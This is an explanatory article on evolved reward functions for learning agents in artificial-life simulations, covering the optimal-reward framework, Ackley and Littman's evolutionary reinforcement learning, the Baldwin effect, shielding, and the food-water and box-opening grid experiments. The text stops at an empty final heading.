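# Evolving reward functions for artificial agents that must survive

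## Fitness, reward and learning

Research on the evolution of reward functions lies between machine learning and artificial life. The agents, mostly simulated animals foraging on a small map, learn during their lives by pursuing a numerical signal called the reward. In ordinary machine learning, an engineer decides what earns reward. Here, either a search program or selection among agents that breed and die determines it. Reward functions whose learners eat more, live longer or leave more offspring stay in the population, and the others disappear. Researchers have run such experiments since 1991, some to get better learners and others to find out why animals like what they like. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, takes up a question from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels: if evolution selects for successful descendants, "why do people have utility for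 anything else?"

Selection may keep an agent because it stays alive, even though the agent's reward may come entirely from food, movement or distance from predators.

### How a reinforcement learner works

Reinforcement learning means improving by trial and error. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the state it is in and chooses an action, the action changes the state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The agent's aim is a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

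return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The value function gives the return the agent expects from each state onward.

Suppose a forager has two states, the den and the berry patch. In the den it can stay, for a reward of 0, or walk to the patch, for a reward of −0.1, because walking is tiring. In the patch it eats, for a reward of 1, and then finds itself back in the den. If it always walks, and γ is 0.9, the two values depend on each other:

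V(den) = −0.1 + 0.9 × V(patch)

V(patch) = 1 + 0.9 × V(den)

The solution is about 4.21 for the den and 4.79 for the patch. Staying in for one step and then walking is worth only 0.9 × 4.21, or 3.79. So walking right away is better, even though it is the only action in this world with a negative reward.

The forager does not start out knowing these numbers. One common way to learn them is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q for each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

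Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and all estimates starting at zero, the first walk lowers the estimate for walking to −0.01, while the estimate for staying remains 0. The meal that follows raises only the estimate for eating. Credit for meals reaches the walk slowly, and the estimate for walking does not exceed the estimate for staying until the fourth trip. Before then, the forager leaves the den only when it acts at random. Q-learners usually do this with some small probability ε so that they try actions with lower estimates, but a short-lived forager could still spend much of its life in the den.

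Barto warns that an animal's rewards come from its own nervous system, not from the outside world. The "agent" of the theory corresponds to the part of the animal that handles reward-based learning, and another part of the same nervous system issues the rewards. For example, the signal that makes eating berries rewarding arises in the animal, even though the berries are in the world. It therefore makes sense to think of a reward function as something an animal inherits and evolution can alter.

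### Three quantities in one life

Suppose the forager lives for 1,000 steps, walking whenever it is in the den, and an experimenter measures its fitness by the number of meals it eats. Its fitness is 500. Its total reward is 450, because its 500 walks subtract 50. Its value estimate for the den, if it has learned well, is about 4.2. People often confuse these three quantities. Fitness is the experimenter's score for the whole life, which the forager never sees. The forager receives reward at each step, under a rule it had at birth. Value is the forager's forecast of reward, which it has to learn.

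Psychology has a parallel pair of terms for the last two. A primary reward is rewarding from birth, while a secondary reward becomes rewarding because it has come to predict primary reward, as the walk does here. Barto extends the parallel to evolution, where things come to be rewarding over generations by predicting reproductive success, just as they acquire value within a lifetime by predicting reward.

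*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses an example with three states in a row to show that mistaking value for reward can do a lot of damage. The first state gives a reward of 0 and is slow to leave. The second gives −1 and leads to the third, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the first. A good policy moves through the second state quickly. Suppose someone notices that good things follow the second state and gives the agent a reward of M/20 for being there. If M is large and the first state is slow enough to leave, the agent will stay in the second state forever, which is the worst possible policy under the original reward function. Marklund and colleagues have in mind AI assistants that infer people's goals from their choices, but a reward function that rewarded our forager for walking would also treat a means as an end.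 Evolved reward functions do this all the time, and with some learners it helps.

### The optimal reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the subject its formal framework. It has five ingredients:

- an agent A, meaning a learning algorithm that is complete except for its reward function;
- a space R_A of reward functions that A could use;
- a distribution P(E) over the environments E in which A may have to live;
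- a history h, the record of one lifetime of A in one environment with one reward function r;
- a fitness function F, which turns any such history into a single number, F(h).

The optimal reward function r* is the one whose learner achieves the highest expected fitness:

r* = arg max over r in R_A of the expected F(h), with E drawn from P(E) and h from the life of A in E using r

The fitness function F can measure almost anything, such as meals eaten, children born or steps spent well fed. It need not discount later events as the learner does. In these experiments the learner discounts later rewards, but a meal in the last step of life adds as much to fitness as a meal in the first.

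Finding r* takes two nested loops. The outer loop proposes a reward function. The inner loop then draws an environment, resets the learner's estimates to near zero, runs the learner for a whole lifetime, and computes F(h). The outer loop scores the reward function by averaging F(h) over many such lifetimes in different environments, then proposes another. Singh and colleagues tried every reward function on a grid and scored each by its best result over a range of learning rates and exploration rates. Other researchers generated candidates by mutation and selection. Both methods take a lot of computation, because every candidate needs entire lifetimes of learning.

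In this scheme, nothing an agent learns passes to the next life. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023) call such methods Darwinian in their survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, in contrast to Lamarckian methods, in which offspring inherit learned parameters. They count the lost knowledge as a drawback, but it is an advantage for studying rewards. If newborns differ only in their reward functions, any lasting difference in how they fare must come from those functions or from luck.

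The fitness-based reward, r_F, is the baseline against which all other candidates are compared. It rewards the agent exactly when fitness rises, so the rewards over a lifetime add up to the agent's fitness. If fitness is the number of children, r_F is 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues required that R_A always contain r_F. The optimal reward function, r*, has the highest expected fitness of any member of R_A, so it never does worse than r_F.

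By definition, r* does at least as well as r_F, and the berry forager shows how it could do strictly better. When fitness equals the number of meals, r_F gives 1 for eating and nothing for walking, and the forager needs two trips before it values walking above staying. Adding an inherited reward of 0.1 for walking reduces this to one trip. The difference is trivial here, but it grows with the distance to the food, because this kind of Q-learning passes credit back only one step per visit.

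The guarantee covers only the average over P(E), so r_F may still do better in a particular environment. It also holds only for the true maximum, whereas real searches find approximations; Singh and colleagues claim only that their reward functions confer an advantage. It does not apply when the search space excludes r_F, as in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024), where agents can inherit rewards for eating and moving but not for having offspring.

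A strict gain also seems to require a learner with limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) distinguish the designer's goals from the reward the designer gives the agent. They conjecture that making the two differ has no benefit for an agent with no computational limits, and their foraging experiments fit the conjecture. Samuelson and Swinkels had argued similarly that if people fully understood the causal structure of the world, simply wanting descendants would lead to greater fitness than wanting food and sex.

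Singh and colleagues propose that the search for r* captures whatever stays the same across environments, including the fixed features of the agent itself, while learning captures what is particular to the current environment. Food is good in every life, so a reward for eating can evolve. If the food is in the north corner in one life and the south corner in the next, the agent must learn its location through its value function. Barto would expect a reward for approaching a specific place to evolve only if food had been there generation after generation.

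The idea is plausible, and the experiments with food, water and boxes illustrate it, but they test only part of it. The search covered only reward functions that ignore location, so a reward for being in a particular corner could not have evolved even if the food had stayed in one place.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

The framework also offers an answer to an old question in psychology: how does the reward behind intrinsically motivated behaviour differ from the reward of eating? Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, and extrinsic motivation means doing it for an outcome such as food or a prize. In 1950 Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without being given food or a prize.

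Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that coming from inside the animal doesn't set intrinsic rewards apart, because all reward signals do. Most rewards also depend on conditions both inside and outside the animal. For example, food is less rewarding to a full animal, and curiosity usually needs an object. They also reject the idea that intrinsic rewards are secondary, so that monkeys like puzzles because puzzles once led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such a link, and exploration keeps its appeal without further pairing with food, whereas a secondary reward fades.

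They consider the difference between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards "one of degree". Both are primary rewards, and both exist because they raised fitness, but extrinsic rewards are more directly and reliably connected to reproductive success. Sex is more closely connected to it than childhood play is, but even sex only predicts it, so in a strict sense every primary reward is intrinsic.

Where a reward falls on this continuum depends on F. In the boxes experiment, each meal adds one unit of fitness, so eating is at the extrinsic end. In a world where agents must survive long enough to breed, eating contributes to fitness only indirectly, by keeping them alive.

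### Explicit scores, births and deaths

So far F has been an explicit fitness function, a formula that an experimenter applies to a finished life. In the 2009 food-and-water experiment, a life lasts 75,000 steps whatever the agent does, so no agent starves. The score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

Fitness can also be implicit. Kanagawa and Doya give each agent a store of energy that eating fills and that moving, or just existing, drains. An agent's risk of dying at each step rises as its energy falls and as it ages. Its chance of producing a child grows with its energy, up to 4 in 10,000 per step, and the child takes 40% of its parent's energy. Some reward functions become common because the agents that carry them leave more descendants, without anyone computing a score or choosing which agents reproduce.

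Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, prefers implicit fitness, arguing that a modeller who fixes the measure of success also directs the agents' behaviour, perhaps in ways that suit them badly when conditions change. This argument has some merit, but implicit fitness does not remove the modeller's influence. The modeller still chooses the curves that link energy to deaths and births, and different curves would favour different reward functions.

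Implicit fitness also undermines the idea of a single r*. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) point out in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that when many agents learn side by side, each is part of the others' environment. The best reward function for each agent changes as their policies change, so evolution has no fixed reward function to converge on.

Of the cases that follow, the experiments with food, water and boxes use explicit fitness scores, as do those with a forager that cannot see its food. Fitness is implicit in Ackley and Littman's artificial world of 1991, in Bailey's simulated ecosystem and in a later simulation with predators, described in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025). The robot experiments include both kinds of fitness. Some use a genetic algorithm, which ranks candidates by score. In others,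 described in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2007), agents reproduce by mating, with a probability that depends on their current energy. Abrantes and colleagues also keep fitness implicit, but they write the reward function by hand so that it follows the survival of an agent's genes.

### Paying for life or for its proxies

Singh and colleagues remark that adding a constant to every reward leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. This is correct if the agent cannot affect how long it lives. But if the agent can die, and reward stops at death, adding a positive constant at every step rewards it for staying alive, which can change the optimal behaviour.

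In the berry forager example, life in the den is worth 4.21. If death is worth 0, a forager that has learned this has reason to avoid danger as a means to more meals, even though its reward function rewards only meals. With a small extra reward for every step it is alive, it will also avoid danger, now partly for the sake of being alive. Subtracting 1 from every reward instead would make life in the den worth −5.79, and death would be the better option. The same subtraction would not change the best policy for foragers that cannot die, so experiments with fixed lifespans cannot show whether selection favours a reward for being alive.

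Learning to seek survival is complicated because individuals "cannot learn from death", as Kanagawa and Doya write in their predator study. An agent that dies has no later step on which to correct its estimates. Any caution it learns must come from experiences short of death, such as running low on energy, and any other caution has to be in the reward function from birth.

The first thing to check in an evolved agent is whether its inherited reward function gives more reward for another step of life when food, movement and everything else are held equal. The second is how the agent behaves when survival conflicts with things that usually accompany it, for instance where the richest food shortens life. Given time to relearn, a forager that values survival only as a means to getting food should accept a shorter life whenever that brings it more food in total, while one that receives enough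 reward for being alive should not. In slides for a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx distinguishes two corresponding demands on reward in natural agents, that it be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal and that it be something the agent tries to achieve.

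## Ackley and Littman's artificial world: inheriting a sense of good and bad

An agent that cannot learn from its own death needs some inherited guide to what is good and bad for it. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether natural selection alone could produce one. Their chapter in *Artificial Life II*, which later papers often date to 1991, describes simulated animals that inherit both a way of judging situations and a set of initial instincts. Each animal then learns during its life to do whatever it judges to improve its situation. Animals that judge badly tend to die young and leave few descendants.

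### Plants, trees and carnivores

The agents live on a walled grid of 100 by 100 cells, where plants grow and serve as food. Carnivores, whose behaviour does not evolve, chase any agent they see. An agent can hide from them in a tree, but it has to climb down to eat.

Every agent has energy and health, and it dies when either reaches zero. Moving uses energy, while eating a plant or a corpse restores it. Carnivores and collisions with walls reduce health. An agent with enough energy reproduces, and its offspring inherit its genes with some mutations.

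Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world with their own settings and released the code. In their version, an agent can store 100 units of energy and uses 0.3 per move, so a full store lasts about 333 moves. Eating one plant refills the store. An agent needs 60 units to reproduce and uses up 50 of them. Each attack or collision takes away a tenth of full health. Agents see four cells in each direction and carnivores see six.

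Unlike Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, this world has no formula that sets the chances of birth and death. If the agents get better at finding plants, they have more energy and more offspring, and then more agents compete for the same plants. An experimenter can count the births and deaths, but can change them only indirectly, for example by making movement use more energy.

### Learning from a change in evaluation

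The world gives the agents no reward. Nolfi and Floreano note in *Learning and evolution* that an animal's senses carry a lot of information, but only very indirect information about how well the animal is doing. Evolution may be able to turn some of this sensory information into a reinforcement signal that the animal generates for itself. Ackley and Littman's method for doing this, evolutionary reinforcement learning, gives each agent two small neural networks.

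Both networks receive the same inputs, of which there are 28 in the 2026 version. Twenty-four give the closeness of the nearest wall, plant, tree, carnivore, agent or empty cell in each of the four directions. The other four are the agent's health, its energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant 1. The evaluation network multiplies each input by a weight and combines the results into one number that represents how good the situation is. The action network has two outputs, each giving the probability that a binary digit will be 1, and the two digits together select a direction.

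At each step, the agent does the following:

1. The evaluation network scores the current situation, x_t.
2. The agent subtracts the previous score, giving a reinforcement r_t = E(x_t) − E(x_{t−1}).
3. If r_t is positive, the action network changes so that the last action becomes more likely in the situation where the agent took it. If r_t is negative, that action becomes less likely.
4. The action network chooses the next action, with some randomness.

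The third step uses an algorithm that Ackley and Littman introduced earlier, in *Generalization and Scaling in Reinforcement Learning*. It treats a successful action as the correct answer and trains the network to produce it again. After a failure, it trains the network towards the opposite digits, which is why it is called complementary reinforcement back-propagation. According to *CRBP*, a short description of the algorithm, any standard procedure for training a network on correct answers will work. In the 2026 version, the agent repeats each lesson up to 20 times, and only the sign of the reinforcement matters, so a large improvement has no more effect than a small one.

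The genes specify all the weights of the evaluation network, which never change during life. They also specify the starting weights of the action network, which learning then alters. Offspring inherit the starting weights but not the changes made by learning.

Suppose an agent sees a plant three cells to the north, and its evaluation network has a positive weight for plants in that direction. In the 2026 version, the closeness input is 0.67 at three cells, 0.83 at two and 1 at one. Each step north therefore raises the evaluation, and the agent learns to walk towards plants. With a negative weight, it would learn to walk away from them by the same process.

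Eating the plant removes it from view, which lowers the evaluation, so the agent will learn to avoid eating unless something else makes up for the loss. The gain in energy can do so if the network gives energy enough weight. Otherwise, an agent that likes the sight of plants could stand next to its food and starve.

However, the evaluation network cannot make an agent value being alive as such. The only input that is the same in every living moment is the constant 1. Its weight adds the same amount before and after an action, so it never affects whether the evaluation rises or falls. Evolution can make these agents like energy, health or shelter, and they may live longer as a result, but it cannot give them a reward for one more step of life with everything else equal. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe their agents as maximising survival time, with a constant reward for each step alive, but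 the learning rule they give includes no such reward. Survival time is the experimenters' measure of success, and the agents learn only from changes in evaluation.

### Learning and evolution, together and apart

Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population:

- agents with both learning and evolution;
- agents that learned but did not inherit anything from successful parents;
- agents that evolved but did not learn;
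- agents with fixed random weights;
- agents that moved at random.

Ackley and Littman ran 100 populations of each kind and recorded how long each lasted before it died out or reached the time limit. Populations with both learning and evolution did best. Learning alone came next and did far better than evolution alone, where about 60% of populations were extinct within roughly 1,500 steps.

One likely reason learning helps even when selection has never improved the evaluation network is that a useful evaluation is easier to get by luck than a useful policy. Under the 2026 encoding, an agent evaluates plants as good in all four directions if four weights are positive, which has a 1 in 16 chance if the signs are random. To walk towards plants from birth, it needs the right sign on eight weights, two for each direction, which has a 1 in 256 chance. These are rough estimates because they ignore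 the other inputs. An agent with a useful evaluation network can learn the right actions within its lifetime, while a population without learning may die out before a mutation supplies them.

The original comparison came without error estimates or statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo repeated it with 4,000 populations of each kind, stopping every run at 2,000 steps:

| Population | Mean survival (steps) | Still alive at step 2,000 |
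|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905.4 | 133 |
| Random movement | 863.8 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 92 |

The advantage of learning is clear here too. Evolution adds about 61 steps for populations that also learn, which is several times the statistical error. Evolution without learning does worse than random movement. This is only weak evidence against evolution, because selection needs many generations and 2,000 steps is only about six times as long as an agent can walk on a full store of energy. The time limit also makes it impossible to tell how much longer the most successful populations would have lasted.

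The same experiments suggest not giving inherited values too much credit in short runs. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short ordered lists of soft if-then rules. Rule-based populations that only learned survived for 1,149.1 steps on average, 74 steps longer than neural populations that both learned and evolved, so changing the form of the agent's "brain" helped more than letting the original form evolve. Rule-based populations that both learned and evolved lasted 1,277.1 steps.

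### How learned behaviour becomes innate

Learning can affect evolution even though nobody inherits what their parents learned. In 1896 the psychologists James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan suggested how. If animals survive because they can learn a useful behaviour, those born already able to do part of it have less to learn. Selection favours them over many generations, until their descendants are born with the whole behaviour. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

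Hinton and Nowlan built the first computer model of the Baldwin effect in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each of 1,000 individuals has 20 genes, which control 20 switches. A gene can close its switch, open it, or leave the individual to find a setting by trial and error. Only the combination with every switch closed is useful. Without learning, an individual has a fitness of 20 if it is born with that combination and 1 otherwise, even if it has all but one switch right. There are about a million combinations, so 50 generations of 1,000 random guesses would probably miss the useful one. Turney recounts in *How to Shift Bias* that expected fitness stays at about 1 without learning, but averaged about 11.6 after 50 generations with learning.

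Learning helps in the first phase because an individual with some switches already right can find the others during its life, so selection can favour genomes that are close to the solution. *Development and the Baldwin Effect* (Downing, 2004) describes a second phase, in which chance genetic changes make the learned behaviour innate. This phase depends on learning taking time and resources, because that gives individuals born with the behaviour an advantage over those that must learn it.

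In Ackley and Littman's world, a newborn that has to discover how to reach a plant uses energy on wrong moves and may meet a carnivore on the way, while one that heads for the plant at once can eat and have offspring sooner.

Ackley and Littman looked for the effect in one successful population, which they ran far beyond the original time limit. They compared how fast different genes changed, because a slow rate of change is a sign that selection is maintaining a gene. Most mutations in a gene that matters for survival or reproduction are harmful, and their carriers leave fewer descendants, so the gene changes slowly. Mutations in a gene with no such effect spread or vanish by chance.

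For roughly the first 600,000 steps, the genes that made the evaluation network rate plants as good changed the least. The population apparently depended on agents using this rating to learn to approach food. Later, the genes controlling the agents' initial actions towards plants were more strongly conserved than the evaluation genes, which changed faster. The agents were now born approaching plants, as the Baldwin effect predicts. This is good evidence for a shift in what selection was maintaining, but it comes from one population, which Ackley and Littman had picked because it was doing well.

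### Shielding

Once agents are born doing the right thing, a fault in their evaluation network may do little harm. Ackley and Littman called this shielding, because good innate behaviour protects a bad evaluation from selection. They observed it late in the long run, after more than three million steps.

An agent might be born with a strong tendency to flee carnivores and an evaluation network that rates carnivores as good. Every time it gets away, its evaluation falls, and learning makes it slightly less likely to flee next time. If the instinct is strong enough, or if carnivores are rare, the agent may reproduce long before learning has weakened the instinct much. A neighbour with the same instinct and an evaluation network that rates carnivores as bad would then have hardly any more offspring, so selection would favour the neighbour's genes only weakly.

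Mutations do the rest. Suppose that a weight starts with the right sign and that in each generation a mutation flips the sign with probability m. If selection ignores it, the probability that the sign is right after n generations is

½ [1 + (1 − 2m)ⁿ]

With m at 1%, this is about 83% after 20 generations and 57% after 100. By then the inherited evaluation of carnivores is little better than chance, although every agent in the lineage may still run from them.

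A good instinct shields a bad evaluation from selection to varying degrees. The longer an agent lives, the more time a bad evaluation has to spoil a good instinct, and if it does so before the agent has finished reproducing, selection will start to act on the evaluation again. An agent that has to keep learning also exposes its evaluation to selection. The danger is greatest where instinct has worked well for many generations and then stops working, perhaps because a new kind of food appears. The agents must then learn from an evaluation network that selection has not been maintaining.

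Behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence that evolved agents value survival. A population that avoids predators and finds food may have inherited a liking for both, or it may have inherited the right habits along with a liking for something useless. An experiment could distinguish these cases by keeping the evaluation genes, replacing the starting action weights with random ones, and observing what the agents learn to do. Agents with sound values should learn to look after themselves again, while agents that depended on shielding should get worse with practice.

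The long-lived population died out after nearly nine million steps. A drifting evaluation network could have contributed by teaching agents bad habits, but we cannot tell from a single extinction how much this mattered compared with bad luck or a shortage of food. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo did not run their simulations nearly long enough to settle the question, and they leave shielding and the Baldwin effect to future work.

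Shielding also depends on agents inheriting a policy. In the optimal-reward experiments that Singh and colleagues began in 2009, every learner starts with action estimates close to zero, so it has no good instincts to compensate for a bad reward function. Ackley and Littman's design is closer to biology in this respect, because animals have both instincts and rewards.

### An inherited reward or an inherited value function?

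In their 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues criticize Ackley and Littman's work because it "directly evolves secondary reward functions" and has no theoretical framework. Secondary rewards are predictions of primary ones, so Singh and colleagues are in effect calling the evaluation network a value function. On this view, evolution has supplied predictions that the agents should have learned for themselves, and it remains open what the agents ultimately find rewarding.

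The first criticism correctly describes how the agents use the network. A learner with a value function prefers actions that lead to states of higher value, and Ackley and Littman's agents similarly learn to prefer actions that raise their evaluation. They also don't need to look far ahead, because seeing a distant plant can already raise their evaluation.

The berry forager shows where the comparison fails. Its correct values were 4.21 in the den and 4.79 in the berry patch. If it inherited an evaluation network that gave these values, its first walk to the patch would raise its evaluation by 0.58, and it would immediately start learning to walk there. But eating takes it back to the den, so its evaluation would then fall by 0.58 and it would learn not to eat. An ordinary reinforcement learner avoids this because the meal gives a reward of 1, which makes up for the drop in value. Ackley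 and Littman's agents have no separate reward, so their evaluation network has to serve as both reward function and value function. It must also account for the meal, for instance through a positive weight on energy.

The label "secondary" also fits the network badly, because the network is innate and experience doesn't change it. The 2010 version of Singh and colleagues' framework allows a reward function to use the whole history of observations and actions, so a reward equal to the change in evaluation between two observations would qualify as primary. It is fairer to say that Ackley and Littman evolved a primary reward in the form of a change in value.

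Unlike a learned value function, an inherited evaluation of this form cannot adjust to local conditions. If carnivores gather around the plants in one part of the world, an agent rewarded for energy and penalised for injury can learn that those plants are a bad sign. An agent that inherits a fixed liking for the sight of plants will still count each one as an improvement. It can learn to stay away only if something else in its evaluation, such as a dislike of carnivores, outweighs the attraction. Its inherited evaluation treats a means as an end, and an observer cannot tell from the weights whether the agent "wants" plants or the energy they provide.

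The complaint about theory is harder to answer. Ackley and Littman did not define a set of possible reward functions or say what would make one of them best. They also let newborns inherit different evaluations and different starting actions, so the success of a lineage does not show that its evaluations were good. Shielding is an example of this problem, but a design in which only the reward function could evolve would never have revealed it.

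## Food, water and boxes: searching thousands of reward functions

Singh and colleagues' own experiments vary only the reward function. Unlike Ackley and Littman's world, theirs has no carnivores, and every agent lives for a fixed number of steps, so none can die. Fitness is the amount of food an agent eats, which stands in for survival. Singh and colleagues call this a surrogate for reproductive success and remark that they could just as well have counted procreation events.

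### The hungry-thirsty experiment

The world is a 6 by 6 grid. Inner walls divide it into four rooms, with gaps between them. One corner always has food and another always has water. The experimenters choose these two corners at random for each life, from 12 possible placements, and keep them fixed until the life ends.

At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. Moves sometimes fail, leaving it in place. After eating, the agent is not hungry for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking ends its thirst, but thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each later step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, so an agent that stays beside the food soon gets nothing from it.

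The agent is a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.99. It learns from its position, its hunger and its thirst, but its reward depends only on hunger and thirst. A reward function is therefore just four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of these functions and compared three classes:

- simple fitness-based functions, which give a positive reward when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise;
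- fitness-based functions, which can use any two numbers, one for being hungry and one for not being hungry;
- all other functions, which can also distinguish thirst.

The best function of all was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many reward functions that took thirst into account beat the best fitness-based function throughout the agent's life of 75,000 steps. The best simple fitness-based function did very poorly.

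The winning reward function gives more reward for being fed and thirsty than for being fed and not thirsty. This looks odd but probably matters little, because an agent is fed and thirsty only when thirst returns right after a meal. That happens after about one meal in ten, and the agent can't cause it.

The more important difference is between the rewards for the two hungry states, where the agent spends most of its life. Singh and colleagues call this difference the thirst penalty, and for the winner it is −0.01 − (−0.05), or 0.04. They grouped the reward functions by thirst penalty and took the highest fitness in each group, which peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty within a narrow range.

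Singh and colleagues examined one agent's learned policy and found that the agent went back and forth along the corridor between food and water. Its choices in the rest of the grid were mostly random, because it seldom went there.

### Why too much reward for drinking means less food

Some of the other reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer than the winning one did, but those agents ate less. Singh and colleagues explain that being free of thirst was so rewarding to these agents that they did not eat often enough.

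An agent that stays at the water and drinks at every step is always hungry and never thirsty. Under the winning function, it gets −0.01 per step. It could instead go looking for food. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) gives the distance between two corners as 5, 7, 10 or 15 steps, depending on the placement. If the food is 15 steps away, the agent has a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of getting there before its thirst returns. If thirst returns first, it turns back without eating. If it reaches the food, it eats ten meals on average before it has to leave.

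If moves never failed, an average round trip would take about 19 steps. It would include 2.1 meals, 8.1 steps of being hungry but not thirsty, and 8.7 steps of being both. A meal brings 0.55 on average, so the winning function gives

2.1 × 0.55 − 8.1 × 0.01 − 8.7 × 0.05 ≈ 0.6

per trip, or 0.03 per step. This is better than −0.01, so the agent should go. With a thirst penalty of 0.4 instead of 0.04, the same trip would give about −2.5, or −0.13 per step. The agent would then do better to stay at the water and never eat again.

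The largest penalty that an agent can bear before this happens depends on the distance:

| Steps from water to food | Chance of arriving before thirst returns | Meals per trip | Largest thirst penalty at which trips pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 5.9 | about 0.73 |
| 15 | 21% | 2.1 | about 0.13 |

The agent gets its reward function before it knows how far apart food and water are, so the penalty has to work for both distances. Failed moves lengthen the trips and lower these limits further. The calculation also leaves out learning, which probably narrows the useful range of penalties. Until an agent finds the food, it knows no better place than the water, and a large penalty gives it more reason to stay there. But with a very small penalty, it has little reason to drink until it learns that drinking leads to meals.

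The danger is that an agent stays forever in a state that was only useful as a step towards something else, as in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example. They prove that this happens whenever someone uses the correct value function, plus any constant, as the reward function and the final reward M is large enough. If the first state takes ten steps to leave on average, any M above about 1.12 is large enough.

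Dabney and Barto had already seen something similar in practice when they used the optimal value function as the reward function on a grid with three rooms and one goal. It did worse than random negative rewards. The agent spent most of its time in a cell that was not the goal, apparently because it had found a loop of cells with positive rewards. Rewarding the agent for reaching the goal and for each *change* in value worked well. The agent then gains by getting closer to the goal and loses by moving away, so it gains nothing by going round a loop.

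### Rewarding an agent for opening empty boxes

The boxes experiment uses the same grid, with two boxes in randomly chosen corners instead of food and water. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent can eat only during that step. Then the box is fully open and the food is gone. At each step, an open box has a 10% chance of closing and refilling with food.

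Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions that depended on hunger and on the state of the two boxes. They ran them under two conditions. In the constant condition, an agent lives for 10,000 steps and there is food throughout. In the step condition, it lives for 20,000 steps, but the boxes are empty for the first 10,000. These were the best reward functions, with the best fitness-based ones for comparison:

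| State | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
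| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best function gives a positive reward for opening a box, even if the agent does not go on to eat. In the step condition, opening a box gives a reward of −0.01, which is still negative but better than the −0.05 a hungry agent otherwise gets.

Because of this small difference, the agent learns where the boxes are, how to get from one to the other and how to open them before there is any food. When food appears at step 10,000, the agent only has to learn to eat it. Singh and colleagues found that such agents gathered food at a nearly constant rate from then on.

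An agent with the fitness-based function gets −0.01 at every step of the first half, whatever it does. Its estimates for all actions therefore approach −0.01 / (1 − 0.99), or −1, so it has no reason to prefer opening a box to any other action. When the food arrives, it still has to learn that opening boxes leads to meals, so its rate of eating rises only gradually.

A reward for opening boxes lasts for the agent's whole life. Starting the agent with a high estimate of the value of opening boxes would help only temporarily, because the agent would learn to lower that estimate after finding enough boxes empty.

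The learner cannot know that food is coming. Selection can still favour a reward for opening boxes, because the outer loop scores whole lives and food eventually appears in every one. Singh and colleagues compare the first half of each life to childhood play. The comparison is reasonable, but the experimenters influenced what the agents played with by letting reward depend on the boxes and by choosing the candidate values after some experience with this world. The search could therefore produce a liking for opening boxes, but not general curiosity.

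As with water, agents could overdo opening the boxes. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time than the winner did, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

The best functions also give more reward for a meal when both boxes are open, which encourages the agent to run between them. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed at one box and waited for it to close. Singh and colleagues argue that running leads to more food in most box placements, because the average trip takes less than the ten steps a box takes to close. Dabney and Barto instead conclude that waiting is optimal. They put the probability that the current box closes before the agent could reach the other at 0.684, although the distances they list give about 0.57.

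How often each agent eats is a better comparison than this probability, because the first box also has time to close while an agent walks to the second, and it may be ready when the agent gets back. If moves never failed, an agent that waits would eat about once every 12 steps. An agent that runs would eat about once every 9.5 steps if the boxes are 5 steps apart, but only about once every 17 steps if they are 15 apart. By this estimate, running is better at distances of 5 and 7, which occur in half of all lives, and waiting is better at 10 and 15. A reward function that encourages running in every life can therefore be the best on average even though many individual agents would do better by waiting.

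### Optimistic starting values

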